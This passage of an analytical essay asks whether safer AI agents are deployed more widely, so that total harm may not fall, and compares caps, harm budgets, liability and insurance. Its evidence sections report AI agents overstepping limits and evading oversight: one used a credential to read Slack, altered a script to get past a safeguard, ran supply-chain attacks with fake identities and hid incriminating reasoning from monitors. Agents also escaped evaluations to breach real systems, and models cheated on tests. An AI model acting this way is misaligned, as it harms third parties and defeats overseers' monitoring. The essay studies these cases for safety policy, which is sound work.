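The calculation also needs an accurate figure for the risk to each user. "Light" cigarettes produced less tar in smoking machines, but smokers compensated by taking deeper or more frequent puffs. In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had brought an important benefit to public health. Tests of an AI agent could mislead in the same way if firms use the agent differently from the testers. Firms might then expand its use because of a safety gain that exists only in the test.

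### What separates large responses from small ones

People respond more when they want much more of something than they can afford. Lighting is the classic case. Spending on it stayed at a roughly constant share of national income for three centuries, despite huge gains in efficiency. Stern notes that this would imply a direct rebound of 100 percent if demand for light grew in proportion to income and efficiency gains explained the whole fall in its price. Both are large assumptions, but people who lived by candlelight clearly wanted much more light than they could afford.

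The response to petrol prices in the United States was several times weaker in 2001–2006 than in 1975–1980. Americans had become richer, so fuel costs probably restricted their driving less. Demand for washing is even closer to saturation, since a household has only so many dirty clothes. Heun et al. (2025), in *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, Part I*, include satiated demand in their framework for this reason. Trammell's argument about a ceiling on useful capability implies the same decline.

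Unmet demand does not fully explain the size of the response. Gillingham and colleagues expected stronger responses in poorer countries, but the most common estimates there were between 0.10 and 0.40, similar to those in rich countries. The data are weak, and people who already own a car in a low-income country may have little unmet demand.

For AI agents, Demirer and colleagues' findings suggest a lot of unmet demand in programming and little in translation. A single ε for all agents would hide this difference.

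Responses also tend to grow as people have more time to adjust. After a fall in fuel costs, a driver can take an extra trip the same day but needs years to move further from work. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026) uses a theoretical model of households that invest in efficiency. It finds that the probability of backfire rises over time if the investment is cheap enough relative to what it saves on basic energy needs, and that backfire never occurs otherwise.

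Brockway and colleagues point out that rebound can sometimes shrink over time, because lower demand can lead energy companies to invest less, which later raises prices. A firm can give AI agents more tasks within days, but it may take years to reorganise its staff around them. A study that covers only the first few months after a release would therefore capture the early increase in tasks and miss much of the effect of reorganisation.

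People also have to notice a safety gain before they can respond to it. Racing drivers know about every new restraint, while few motorists could say how well their steering column absorbs a crash. But noticing is not enough, since motorists notice seat belts and Cohen and Einav still found little sign that belts made them careless. Racing drivers gain much more from taking an extra risk, which may explain why they respond more strongly.

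Firms can easily see whether an agent finishes more of its tasks, but rare harms are hard to observe and often fall on other people. A safety gain that reduces only such harms should therefore have a fairly small ε, perhaps within the range for driving. When a release also makes the agent visibly more capable, use could grow far more, and the energy figures give little reason to expect total harm to fall.

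## What do the figures on deployed AI systems show?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the deployment elasticity, ε, for AI systems. Demirer and colleagues measured how use responds to price, and *State of AI* observed that better reliability often increases use, but neither compared the volume of use with the rate of harmful failures. Companies, governments and journalists have published separate figures on how much people use AI systems, how often the systems misbehave and how much damage they can do. Some of these figures help show whether total harm is rising, but they don't show how much of the growth in use came from safety gains.

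### How fast is use growing?

Anthropic reports that the number of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If each person had used it as much as before, the failure rate would have had to halve in about six weeks to hold total harm steady. ChatGPT has a much larger user base, roughly 800 million people a week in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

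Neither figure counts actions. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question and a programmer whose agent works all day each count as one user. Newcomers to Claude Code tend to give it less freedom than experienced users do, so its actions may not have doubled when its users did.

Researchers who study actions directly usually work with samples. Anthropic drew almost a million tool calls at random from its customers' traffic, which shows how the calls divide between fields but not the total number. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field for more than a few percent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied 177,000 tools that agents can use, but that count doesn't show how often agents call each tool, which could range from never to millions of times a day.

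### Is the failure rate falling?

Rabanser and colleagues made the longest comparison across model generations, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In their simulated customer service, recent models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

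Other parts of their results improved much less. When they ran the same task five times, agents that could solve it often failed on some attempts, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. This combination is fairly favourable for limiting total harm. Rule violations are close to what p measures, and customers are more likely to notice unreliability than rule violations, which gives them a reason not to hand an unreliable agent much more work.

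The test is too small to measure the failure rates that matter at scale. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 customer-service tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, for 130 runs per model. A model with no violations in 130 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of about 2 percent, but the opening example concerns rates of 1 in 10,000. A language model also judged what counted as a violation, and it can make mistakes.

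Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misbehaves more or less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts. In one of the flagged cases, Astra used a service credential to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to get around a safeguard.

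*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a different kind of simulation, in which AISI tested whether the same models would attack software outside the scope of a security test. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. It delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects and used fake identities to deceive their developers. Astra completed such attacks far more often than Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed one.

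| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags on internal coding tasks | 73 in 54,218 | 34 in 54,218 | down 53% |
| Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | up 4.6-fold |

Both results can be right, because an average failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose that a flag and a completed attack each count as one failure, and that every task resembles either AISI's test or OpenAI's. Astra's average failure rate is then lower than Sol's only if fewer than about 1 in 320 tasks resemble AISI's. So a developer could report a large improvement on ordinary work while a small change in what customers ask for raised the overall failure rate.

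AISI's test conditions probably made attacks more likely than they would be in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Astra also often asked for permission first, and an automated reply left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes treated that reply as approval, whereas a person would presumably have refused. However, Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently when it notices it is in a simulation than when it believes its targets are real.

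OpenAI's figures have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what its monitoring can detect. The system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 37 percent of Astra's, the two models' true rates would be equal. That would be a large drop in detection, so most of the improvement may well be real, but the flags alone can't rule out such a drop.

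Rates also vary widely between settings. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes, and that Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's own monitoring raised moderate-severity alerts in at most about 1 in 10,000 internal agent sessions, many of them deliberate tests.

The evidence suggests that p has fallen for routine customer service and coding, but it may have risen for difficult tasks where breaking a rule helps the agent reach its goal.

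### How much damage can one failure do?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into it. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios, Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the break-in as "the first true AI safety incident."

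A single incident of this kind can do more harm than many ordinary failures. If a breach cost a hypothetical $10 million, it would equal 20,000 of the $500 failures in the opening example, or 200 days of the company's harm at the start. Halving the company's failure rate with use unchanged would prevent 18,250 small failures a year and save about $9.1 million. One extra breach a year would more than cancel that saving, but an analyst who only counted failures would still see a large improvement.

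Claude models later gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations after someone misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. The Hugging Face and Claude breaches happened during developers' evaluations, so growth in customer use didn't directly cause them. This kind of harm depends more on the number of evaluations and the security of the test environments.

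Models can also do more and more damage when they fail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI gave each model network access and told it to take administrative control of the research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively.

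This test measures what the models can do under favourable conditions. AISI reported that it had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, that nobody was defending the network during the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test therefore doesn't provide a value for h. But an agent that ignores its limits can do more harm if it can get through defences that would have stopped an earlier model.

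For everyday use, Anthropic's sample suggests that few actions could do lasting damage. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At the company in the opening example, that would be 8,000 irreversible actions a day out of 1 million, and at the original failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.8 irreversible failures a day. If the failure rate halves, use triples and the irreversible share also triples, there will be 3.6 a day. Anthropic expects agents to expand from software into fields where mistakes are more serious, so the present share may not last. (Claude itself classified the actions, with only limited information about what happened next.)

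### A worked case: conversations about suicide

Conversations with ChatGPT about suicide are one of the few cases with published figures for both scale and improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

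OpenAI had updated the model to recognise distress better and direct people to professional help. It estimates that the rate of responses that fell short of its standards for such conversations ("poor responses") dropped by 65 percent in live use. We can work out how much growth would cancel that gain.

Suppose weekly users grow from 800 million to 1.2 billion, while the share who have these conversations and the number of messages each person sends stay the same. The number of people affected each week rises from 1.2 million to 1.8 million. With 1.5 times as much use, the rate of poor responses has to fall by one third to keep their total number unchanged. A 65 percent cut in the rate reduces the total to 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525 of its old level, a drop of almost half. Weekly users would have to reach about 2.3 billion before the total returned to where it started.

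OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations. They found smaller improvements than the estimates from live use:

| Kind of conversation | Cut in live use | Cut found by clinicians | Total after growth, live estimate | Total after growth, clinicians' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 52.5 | 72 |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 52.5 | 91.5 |
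| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 42% | 30 | 87 |

The totals are scaled so that the level before the update is 100, and they assume the same growth to 1.2 billion users. All six cuts exceed one third, though the clinicians' figure for psychosis and mania only narrowly does. If each person also sent 10 percent more such messages, the total for that figure would rise slightly above 100.

The live estimates compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests against the previous GPT-5. In conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 92 percent, which means poor responses fell by 89 percent. Depending on the test and the baseline, the improvement in this area is 39, 65 or 89 percent. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71 to 77 percent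 of the time.

Rare conversations are also hard to count. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector found all of these but also wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of the other messages, its count would be about twice the true number. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

If OpenAI's estimates are roughly right, the number of poor responses probably fell despite strong growth in use. But some poor responses harm no one and a few could contribute to a death, so the fall in harm may differ from the fall in poor responses.

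The example also gives a rough upper limit for the average ε. If the safety gain caused all of the growth to 1.2 billion users, ε would be ln 1.5 / ln(1/0.35), or 0.39. Using the clinicians' figure for suicide and self-harm, it would be 0.55. The true value is probably much lower, since most people choose ChatGPT for reasons largely unrelated to how it handles a crisis. It could exceed the limit only if use would have shrunk without the safety gain.

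### Do people give agents more freedom over time?

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

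The increase in automatic approval looks like a weakening of checks, which would raise u, the share of failures that checks miss. If people who approve each action catch nine in ten harmful errors and people who approve automatically catch none, u rises from 28 to 46 percent when automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 percent of sessions. The model's own failure rate must then fall by 39 percent to compensate. If interruptions catch half the errors in automatic sessions, u rises from 18 to 26 percent, and the failure rate must fall by 31 percent. Anthropic has no figures on how many errors either method catches, and people who watch an agent and step in at the right moment might catch more errors than people who click "approve" a hundred times.

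Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Even if every turn in the top thousandth had lengthened from 25 to 45 minutes, the average over all turns would have risen by only 1.2 seconds. These long turns are therefore weak evidence about total volume, though they may matter for severity if people use them for their most ambitious work.

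These changes don't show that ε is high, because Anthropic compared people by how much experience they had, not by how often their agents failed. A user can grow more confident in an agent whose reliability hasn't changed. Anthropic thinks models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, so part of the increase could be a delayed response to earlier improvements. The longest turns also lengthened steadily, rather than jumping with each new model release as they probably would have if better capabilities were the only cause.

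The share of users who approve everything automatically can also change because the mix of users changes, even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users approve everything automatically from their first session. If all 200 keep using the product and 500 of the other 800 give up, the share rises from 20 to 40 percent. Growth in the number of users can also hide a change in behavior, because inexperienced newcomers pull the average down.

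Data on Anthropic's own staff come closer to linking performance with freedom. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But how much reliability improved depends on the starting success rate. If success rose from 30 to 60 percent, failures fell from 70 to 40 percent, a 1.75-fold gain in reliability, whereas if it rose from 45 to 90 percent, failures fell from 55 to 10 percent, a 5.5-fold gain. These are also failures to complete a task, most of which are harmless. Fewer interventions per session could mean that staff supervised Claude Code less or that fewer problems arose.

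### Why can't incident databases settle the question?

A complete record of every harmful failure and its cost would measure total harm directly, without any data on the number of actions. Real databases contain only the incidents that someone notices and reports. The number of incidents in a database is therefore roughly

Reported incidents = N × p × d

where d is the share of harmful failures that reach the database. Suppose the number of reports doubles from 100 to 200 in a year. If use tripled and d stayed the same, the failure rate fell by a third. If use and d both stayed the same, the failure rate doubled. If d rose from 10 to 20 percent because journalists became more interested in AI, the number of harmful failures didn't change at all. The database records the same doubling in all three cases.

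The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an international economic organisation, shows how much reports can depend on press coverage. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the launch of a model. The OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), published four days later, covers the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and complaints that it had not properly cited earlier mathematical work. Both entries draw on news articles. Such a monitor is useful for learning what kinds of problem people are worried about, but adding up its entries would not produce a failure rate, since neither of these includes the number of actions Astra took.

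When one organisation controls all the runs, its incident report can give the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests, which involved the code-sharing platform GitHub, had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Civil Service World reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AISI ran the test 122 times with several models, and an agent took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs. That is a rate of 8 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs are independent.

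Even here, the count depends on the unit. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions by the two models involved. The same event could therefore count as 1 incident, 10 failed runs or 19 harmful actions. The 8 percent also comes from a challenge that drew attention because something went wrong in it, so the rate across all of AISI's tests would be lower.

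Better reporting can create a false trend. If a developer introduces a safeguard and a better monitor at the same time, harmful failures may fall while recorded ones rise. Having people check a fixed random sample of actions in the same way each year would avoid this. The sample would need to be large, because at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, checking 100,000 actions would turn up only about ten failures.

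### What study would measure ε?

To estimate ε, researchers need a safety change that reaches only some customers while the agent's price and capability stay the same for everyone. The companies' past changes rarely meet these conditions. OpenAI added misbehaviour monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so there is no comparison group of Astra customers without it. Customers who moved from Sol to Astra also got a more capable model.

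Comparisons can also mislead when a change affects only some conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes how OpenAI began to send some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer before it answers and applies safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI chose these conversations because they showed signs such as acute distress, and people in distress may use ChatGPT differently whichever model answers them. The other model also differed in more than safety.

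A better test would use a narrow safeguard, such as one that stops a coding agent from deleting files outside its current project. The developer could give the safeguard to a random half of its business customers, and to the rest six months later. Many companies already introduce features in stages, so the delay needn't be unusual, though it would be hard to justify for a safeguard against serious injury or death.

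The developer should assign whole organisations to each group rather than individual users. If one employee has the safer agent and a colleague doesn't, the firm may move work from one agent to the other, which would raise the safer agent's use without changing the firm's total. For the same reason, researchers should ask firms about their use of other companies' agents, because work moved from a rival's product isn't new work for AI as a whole.

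The analysis is then simple. Suppose that over six months, use grows by 30 percent in organisations without the safeguard and by 56 percent in organisations with it, and that the safeguard doubles reliability. The first group shows how much use would have grown anyway, so the safeguard raised use by a factor of 1.56/1.30 = 1.2:

ε = ln 1.2 / ln 2 = 0.26

An analyst who looked only at the second group and attributed all its growth to the safeguard would get ln 1.56 / ln 2 = 0.64.

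Measuring the change in reliability may be harder than measuring use. If each group takes 1 million actions and the failure rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, researchers would expect only 100 and 50 failures. The gain in reliability could plausibly be from 1.4-fold to 2.8-fold, which puts ε between 0.18 and 0.52. With 10 million actions in each group, the range for ε narrows to between 0.23 and 0.31. These ranges cover only chance variation in the number of failures. Organisations' use also varies for many other reasons, so the study would need many organisations too.

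Researchers would have to find the failures by checking a random sample of actions in both groups, because customers who trust the agent more may check less and report fewer failures. The same checks would show whether ε_u and ε_h are above zero, if researchers recorded how many errors the customer missed and how serious they were.

The developer could measure how much the response depends on publicity by telling only some of the organisations that receive the safeguard about it. Any extra use among those not told would come from experience with the agent, and the difference between the two groups would show the effect of the announcement. Small firms rarely see a harmful failure, so nearly all of their response might come from the announcement.

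A six-month study of existing customers would miss firms that start to use agents only because they have become safer. To include them, the developer could offer the safeguard first in randomly chosen regions and count everyone who signs up there. The study would also miss slower changes, such as reorganising a department around agents, and it might fall between two thresholds at which use jumps. Repeating it with safeguards of different sizes and in different fields would show whether a value such as 0.26 holds for payments and medical notes as well as for code.

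## Which rules hold down total harm when deployment responds to safety?

Nobody has measured the deployment elasticity, ε, for AI systems, but regulators don't have to wait for a measurement, because some rules fix its value. A limit on the number of actions stops use from growing past that limit, however safe the agents become. Other rules target the failure rate or the price of using an agent and leave the number of actions to the firm.

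### Standards, caps and budgets

Suppose a regulator oversees the company in the opening example, whose agents take 1 million actions a day and do $50,000 of harm. Engineers halve the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the company would like to triple its use. What happens next depends on the rule:

| Rule | Actions per day | Harm per day | Average ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: at most 1 failure in 10,000 actions | 3 million | $75,000 | 1.58 |
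| Harm budget: at most $50,000 a day | 2 million | $50,000 | 1 |
| Cap that rises with the square root of reliability | 1.41 million | $35,400 | 0.5 |
| Fixed cap: at most 1 million actions a day | 1 million | $25,000 | 0 |

The company already met the standard, so the standard doesn't slow its expansion. To hold harm at $50,000, the regulator would have to tighten the standard to 1 in 30,000, and tighten it again whenever use grew. A standard still keeps the worst agents off the market, and a regulator can test an agent against it before deployment.

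A fixed cap sets ε to zero as long as the company wants more actions than the cap allows, so every safety gain reduces total harm proportionally. A harm budget sets ε to one because it lets the company take more actions as each becomes safer. Total harm then stays the same until the company runs out of useful work. If the failure rate fell tenfold, the budget would allow 10 million actions a day, but a company that wanted only 4 million would do $20,000 of harm. A regulator who wants something in between can let the cap rise more slowly than reliability, as in the third row.

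These rules also give firms different reasons to work on safety. Under a fixed cap, a company with safer agents can't run more of them, so it gains only by reducing its own losses. Under a budget, it can double its volume each time it halves its failure rate. Any given safety gain reduces total harm more under a cap, but a budget probably encourages firms to make more of them.

Firms can get around both kinds of limit. If a cap counts tool calls, a firm can do more with each call, since one database command can delete a single record or a million. The firm may also keep its most profitable actions, and those may have the most expensive failures. A budget in dollars accounts for severity, but it depends on an estimate of the failure rate. A firm that detects only half of its failures could take twice as many actions as the budget should allow.

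### Negligence and strict liability

Accident law has a similar gap. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared two rules for who pays after an accident. Under negligence, people who cause harm pay for it only if they took less than "due care". Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were.

In one of his examples, careful taxi drivers still hit a pedestrian now and then. Under negligence they pay nothing for those accidents, so competition pushes fares down to the cost of running the taxis. Passengers then take more rides than they would if fares included the harm to pedestrians, and there are too many accidents. Under strict liability, drivers are also careful, but they raise their fares by the expected accident loss per ride, so passengers take fewer rides.

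For AI agents, negligence therefore works much like a standard per action. It limits p and leaves N free. (Shavell assumed that harm grows in proportion to activity, as it does in N × p × h, but he noted that his conclusions don't depend on this.)

Courts could in principle count excessive activity as carelessness. Shavell thinks they usually don't because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, which they are poorly placed to judge. They might also struggle to find out how many miles the person drove. This second difficulty is smaller with AI agents, since operators can log every action, but a court would still have no obvious way to tell how many actions were too many.

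Even if a court set the right activity level for each firm, the total could still be wrong because too many firms might enter the industry. Shavell credits this point to Polinsky (1980), *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting*. Caps and budgets for individual firms have the same weakness. Ten companies that each have a harm budget of $50,000 a day can together do $500,000 of harm a day.

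Firms also tend to neglect anything else that courts leave out of due care. Shavell's example is research into safety technology. If a court looks only at whether a firm used the precautions available at the time, the firm has too little reason to invent better ones.

The law already applies strict liability to a few activities, such as keeping wild animals. Shavell suggests that these activities are easy to single out and impose a substantial risk on others, while the victims are only going about their lives. Running AI agents fits this description fairly well, since a person whose records leak may have only opened a bank account. But courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues against this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If courts applied that restriction to AI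 agents, strict liability would become harder to impose as agents spread, which is when the volume of actions matters most.

### Why harm can rise under the better rule

The full-price model shows how liability changes the response to a safety gain. As before, a job costs $1 to run, a failure does $100 of harm, the price elasticity η is 3, and customers want 1 million jobs a day at a full price of $1. This time, however, all the harm falls on outsiders, so it enters the price only if the law makes the deployer pay. Daily harm is then:

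| Failure rate | No liability | Deployer pays for 1 failure in 10 | Full strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2,000,000 | $1,157,000 | $74,000 |
| 0.5% | $500,000 | $432,000 | $148,000 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $97,000 | $75,000 |

With no liability, the price is $1 at every failure rate, so use stays at 1 million jobs, ε is zero, and harm falls in proportion to the failure rate. Under full liability, cutting the failure rate from 2 to 0.5 percent lowers the price from $3 to $1.50. Use grows eightfold and harm doubles, so the safety gain backfires, with an average ε of 1.5.

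Harm is lower under full liability than under no liability in every row, because customers who have to pay for the harm buy fewer jobs. Someone who judged the rules by ε alone would still choose no liability. At a failure rate of 2 percent, liability deters 96 percent of the jobs customers would otherwise buy. As the agent becomes safer, more of those jobs are worth their full cost, so liability deters fewer of them. Backfire can therefore be a sign that a rule was holding down use when agents were dangerous.

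The customers also gain from the extra jobs. Under full liability, their benefit after running costs and compensation rises from $56,000 to $222,000 a day as the failure rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent. If the compensation is complete, nobody is worse off, even though harm has doubled. With no liability, customers gain $500,000 a day at both failure rates, but outsiders lose $2 million a day at the higher rate and $500,000 at the lower one. Society as a whole therefore loses $1.5 million a day at the higher rate and breaks even at the lower one.

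A deployer who meets the standard of care under negligence pays for no harm, so harm is the same as in the "no liability" column. Shavell shows that courts can partly make up for this by demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile. Suppose an extra check costs 30 cents per job and cuts the failure rate from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. The check costs more than the 20 cents of harm it prevents per job, but it also raises the price to $1.30, which reduces use to 455,000 jobs and harm from $500,000 to $137,000 a day. Customers' benefits minus outsiders' losses rise from zero to $159,000, which is still less than the $222,000 under strict liability without the check.

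Shavell also mentions combining negligence with a tax on the activity. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, a tax of 50 cents per job would produce the same price and volume as strict liability. Victims would still bear their own losses, so they would have a reason to protect themselves, for example by keeping backups. Full compensation weakens that reason, and Shavell proves that no liability rule can by itself give both sides the right incentives. The tax would have to fall as agents became safer, or deployers would pay the same tax per job despite the improvement.

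When the law makes a developer pay for harm, the effect on usage also depends on how the developer charges. If it charges per action, customers pay more for each extra action. If it sells a flat monthly subscription, the fee may rise, but an extra action still costs the customer nothing. Shavell illustrates this problem with lawnmowers. When the manufacturer pays for accidents, the price of a mower reflects the risk, but the higher price gives its owner no reason to mow less often.

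### Insurance as a price per action

An insurer can turn an uncertain loss into a regular cost. The company in the opening example has an expected loss of 5 cents per action before the safety gain and 2.5 cents afterwards. If the company is liable for this loss and its insurer charges by the action, the premium affects how much the company uses its agents in the same way that liability alone would. The premium will be somewhat higher than the expected loss because it also covers the insurer's own costs.

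An insurer may also know more than its customers about how often an agent fails. A small firm rarely sees a harmful failure, but an insurer that covers thousands of small firms could notice when the failure rate changes. If it adjusts its premiums accordingly, firms respond to the actual failure rate instead of the developer's claims. A flat annual fee doesn't work this way, because the firm pays nothing for extra actions until the insurer next revises the fee.

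Many questions about volume then depend on the policy's aggregate limit, which is the most the insurer will pay over a year. Suppose the limit is $20 million. The company's expected losses start at $18.25 million a year and rise to about $27.4 million when the failure rate halves and use triples. The company must then bear about $7.4 million a year itself, buy more cover, or run fewer actions. If a regulator allows agents to operate only while they are insured, they must stop once claims have used up the limit, so the limit works as a harm budget.

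If companies don't have to carry insurance, the limit's effect depends on their wealth. A rich company pays the excess and considers it when deciding how many actions to run. A company with few assets can go bankrupt and leave its victims to bear the rest, so the limit hardly restrains it.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: inability to pay, the chance that nobody sues, administrative costs, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk. The chance of escaping a lawsuit can greatly affect total harm. In the middle column of the liability table, deployers pay for only one failure in ten, and harm at a failure rate of 2 percent is more than fifteen times what it is under full liability. Deployers are likely to escape lawsuits over leaked records, since victims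 may never find out which agent leaked them.

### When compensation isn't possible

Under the test that Gillingham and colleagues apply to rebound, a rise in total harm from AI agents is a net loss only if the uncompensated part of the added harm exceeds the benefit of the extra use. The test is reasonable for wrong charges and deleted files, which money can largely make up for. It works less well when the harm is irreversible or too large for anyone to compensate.

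Shavell acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote about restaurants. Under strict liability, it usually doesn't matter whether diners underestimate the risk of food poisoning, because the restaurant will compensate them. But if the poisoning kills them, compensation can't restore what they lost, so diners who underestimate the risk will eat out more than they would if they knew it.

With very large disasters, the deployer's wealth limits what it can lose. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs agents that have a one in a trillion chance per action of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 per action, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only 1 cent per action. With a running cost of $1 per action and an η of 3, it will run nearly eight times as many actions as it would if it had to pay for all the damage. Insurance can't close much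 of this gap, because few insurers could pay $1 trillion either. If copies of the same model fail together, many of an insurer's customers may make claims at the same time.

A catastrophe that ends civilisation leaves no one to compensate and no court to order compensation. It also removes all later benefits, so comparing one year's extra benefits with that year's ordinary losses would leave out most of the loss. Even a fixed harm budget is inadequate for this risk, because long-term survival requires the yearly hazard to shrink fast enough that its sum over all future years stays finite.

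The case for limiting volume directly is therefore strongest for actions that could contribute to such a disaster. A limit applies before any harm occurs and, unlike the prospect of liability, does not depend on whether the firm could pay for it.

### What volume limits cost

Limits on ordinary agent work can increase total harm. In the opening example, a cap of 1 million actions cuts AI harm from $75,000 to $25,000 a day. But if the clerks do the other 2 million actions, their mistakes cause $200,000 of harm a day, so total harm rises from $75,000 to $225,000. The same would happen if the cap covered only this company and the work went to a rival's agent as unreliable as the clerks.

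A cap can also become outdated. In the liability example, suppose a regulator sets the cap at 296,000 jobs a day, the number customers would buy under strict liability at a failure rate of 0.5 percent. If the rate later falls to 0.1 percent, the cap limits harm to $30,000 a day, compared with $75,000 under strict liability. But customers lose 455,000 jobs a day, which would have been worth $118,000 to them after running costs. After subtracting the roughly $45,000 of harm prevented, the cap causes a net loss of about $72,000 a day.

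That calculation assumes that the permitted jobs are the most valuable ones. A regulator that gave each firm a share based on past use would favour established firms over newcomers with more valuable uses. Letting firms trade their shares would help, though the regulator could still set the total too high or too low. To set the total well, the regulator would need to know the failure rate and the value of the work, which is much the same knowledge that Shavell doubts courts have.

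For ordinary harm that money can compensate, these costs favour liability or a charge per action, as long as victims can identify who harmed them and collect payment. Caps make more sense for a narrow group of actions that could fail catastrophically, where the work lost to a cap is small compared with the possible damage.

### Do AI rules take volume into account?

The unit of a safety limit determines whether the limit restricts volume. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits in several industries. Aviation's limits are per flight-hour, so they don't restrict the total amount of flying. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Running a plant for more hours doesn't raise that limit, but a second plant gets its own.

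For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover harm anywhere in the world over 12 months. If it applied to all the harm from a model in that period, it would be a harm budget, because the total depends on how much people use the model. It would also need to cover all developers together, or the permitted total would grow with each new developer. US rules for rocket launches changed in a similar way when a single limit on three combined dangers replaced a separate limit for each.

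Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. This is sensible, but a capability threshold can rest on an unstated assumption about how much the model will be used. Suppose a developer sets one expecting customers to run 1 million actions a day. If they run 3 million, expected harm triples, but the threshold requires no new safeguards because the model's capabilities haven't changed.

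Developers' own safety frameworks began with capability thresholds too. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found them in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and judged that the companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm rather than how likely it was to do so. The companies have since revised their policies. Some newer proposals do include volume. For example, Anterola and colleagues start their calculation from the number of attempted cyberattacks a year.

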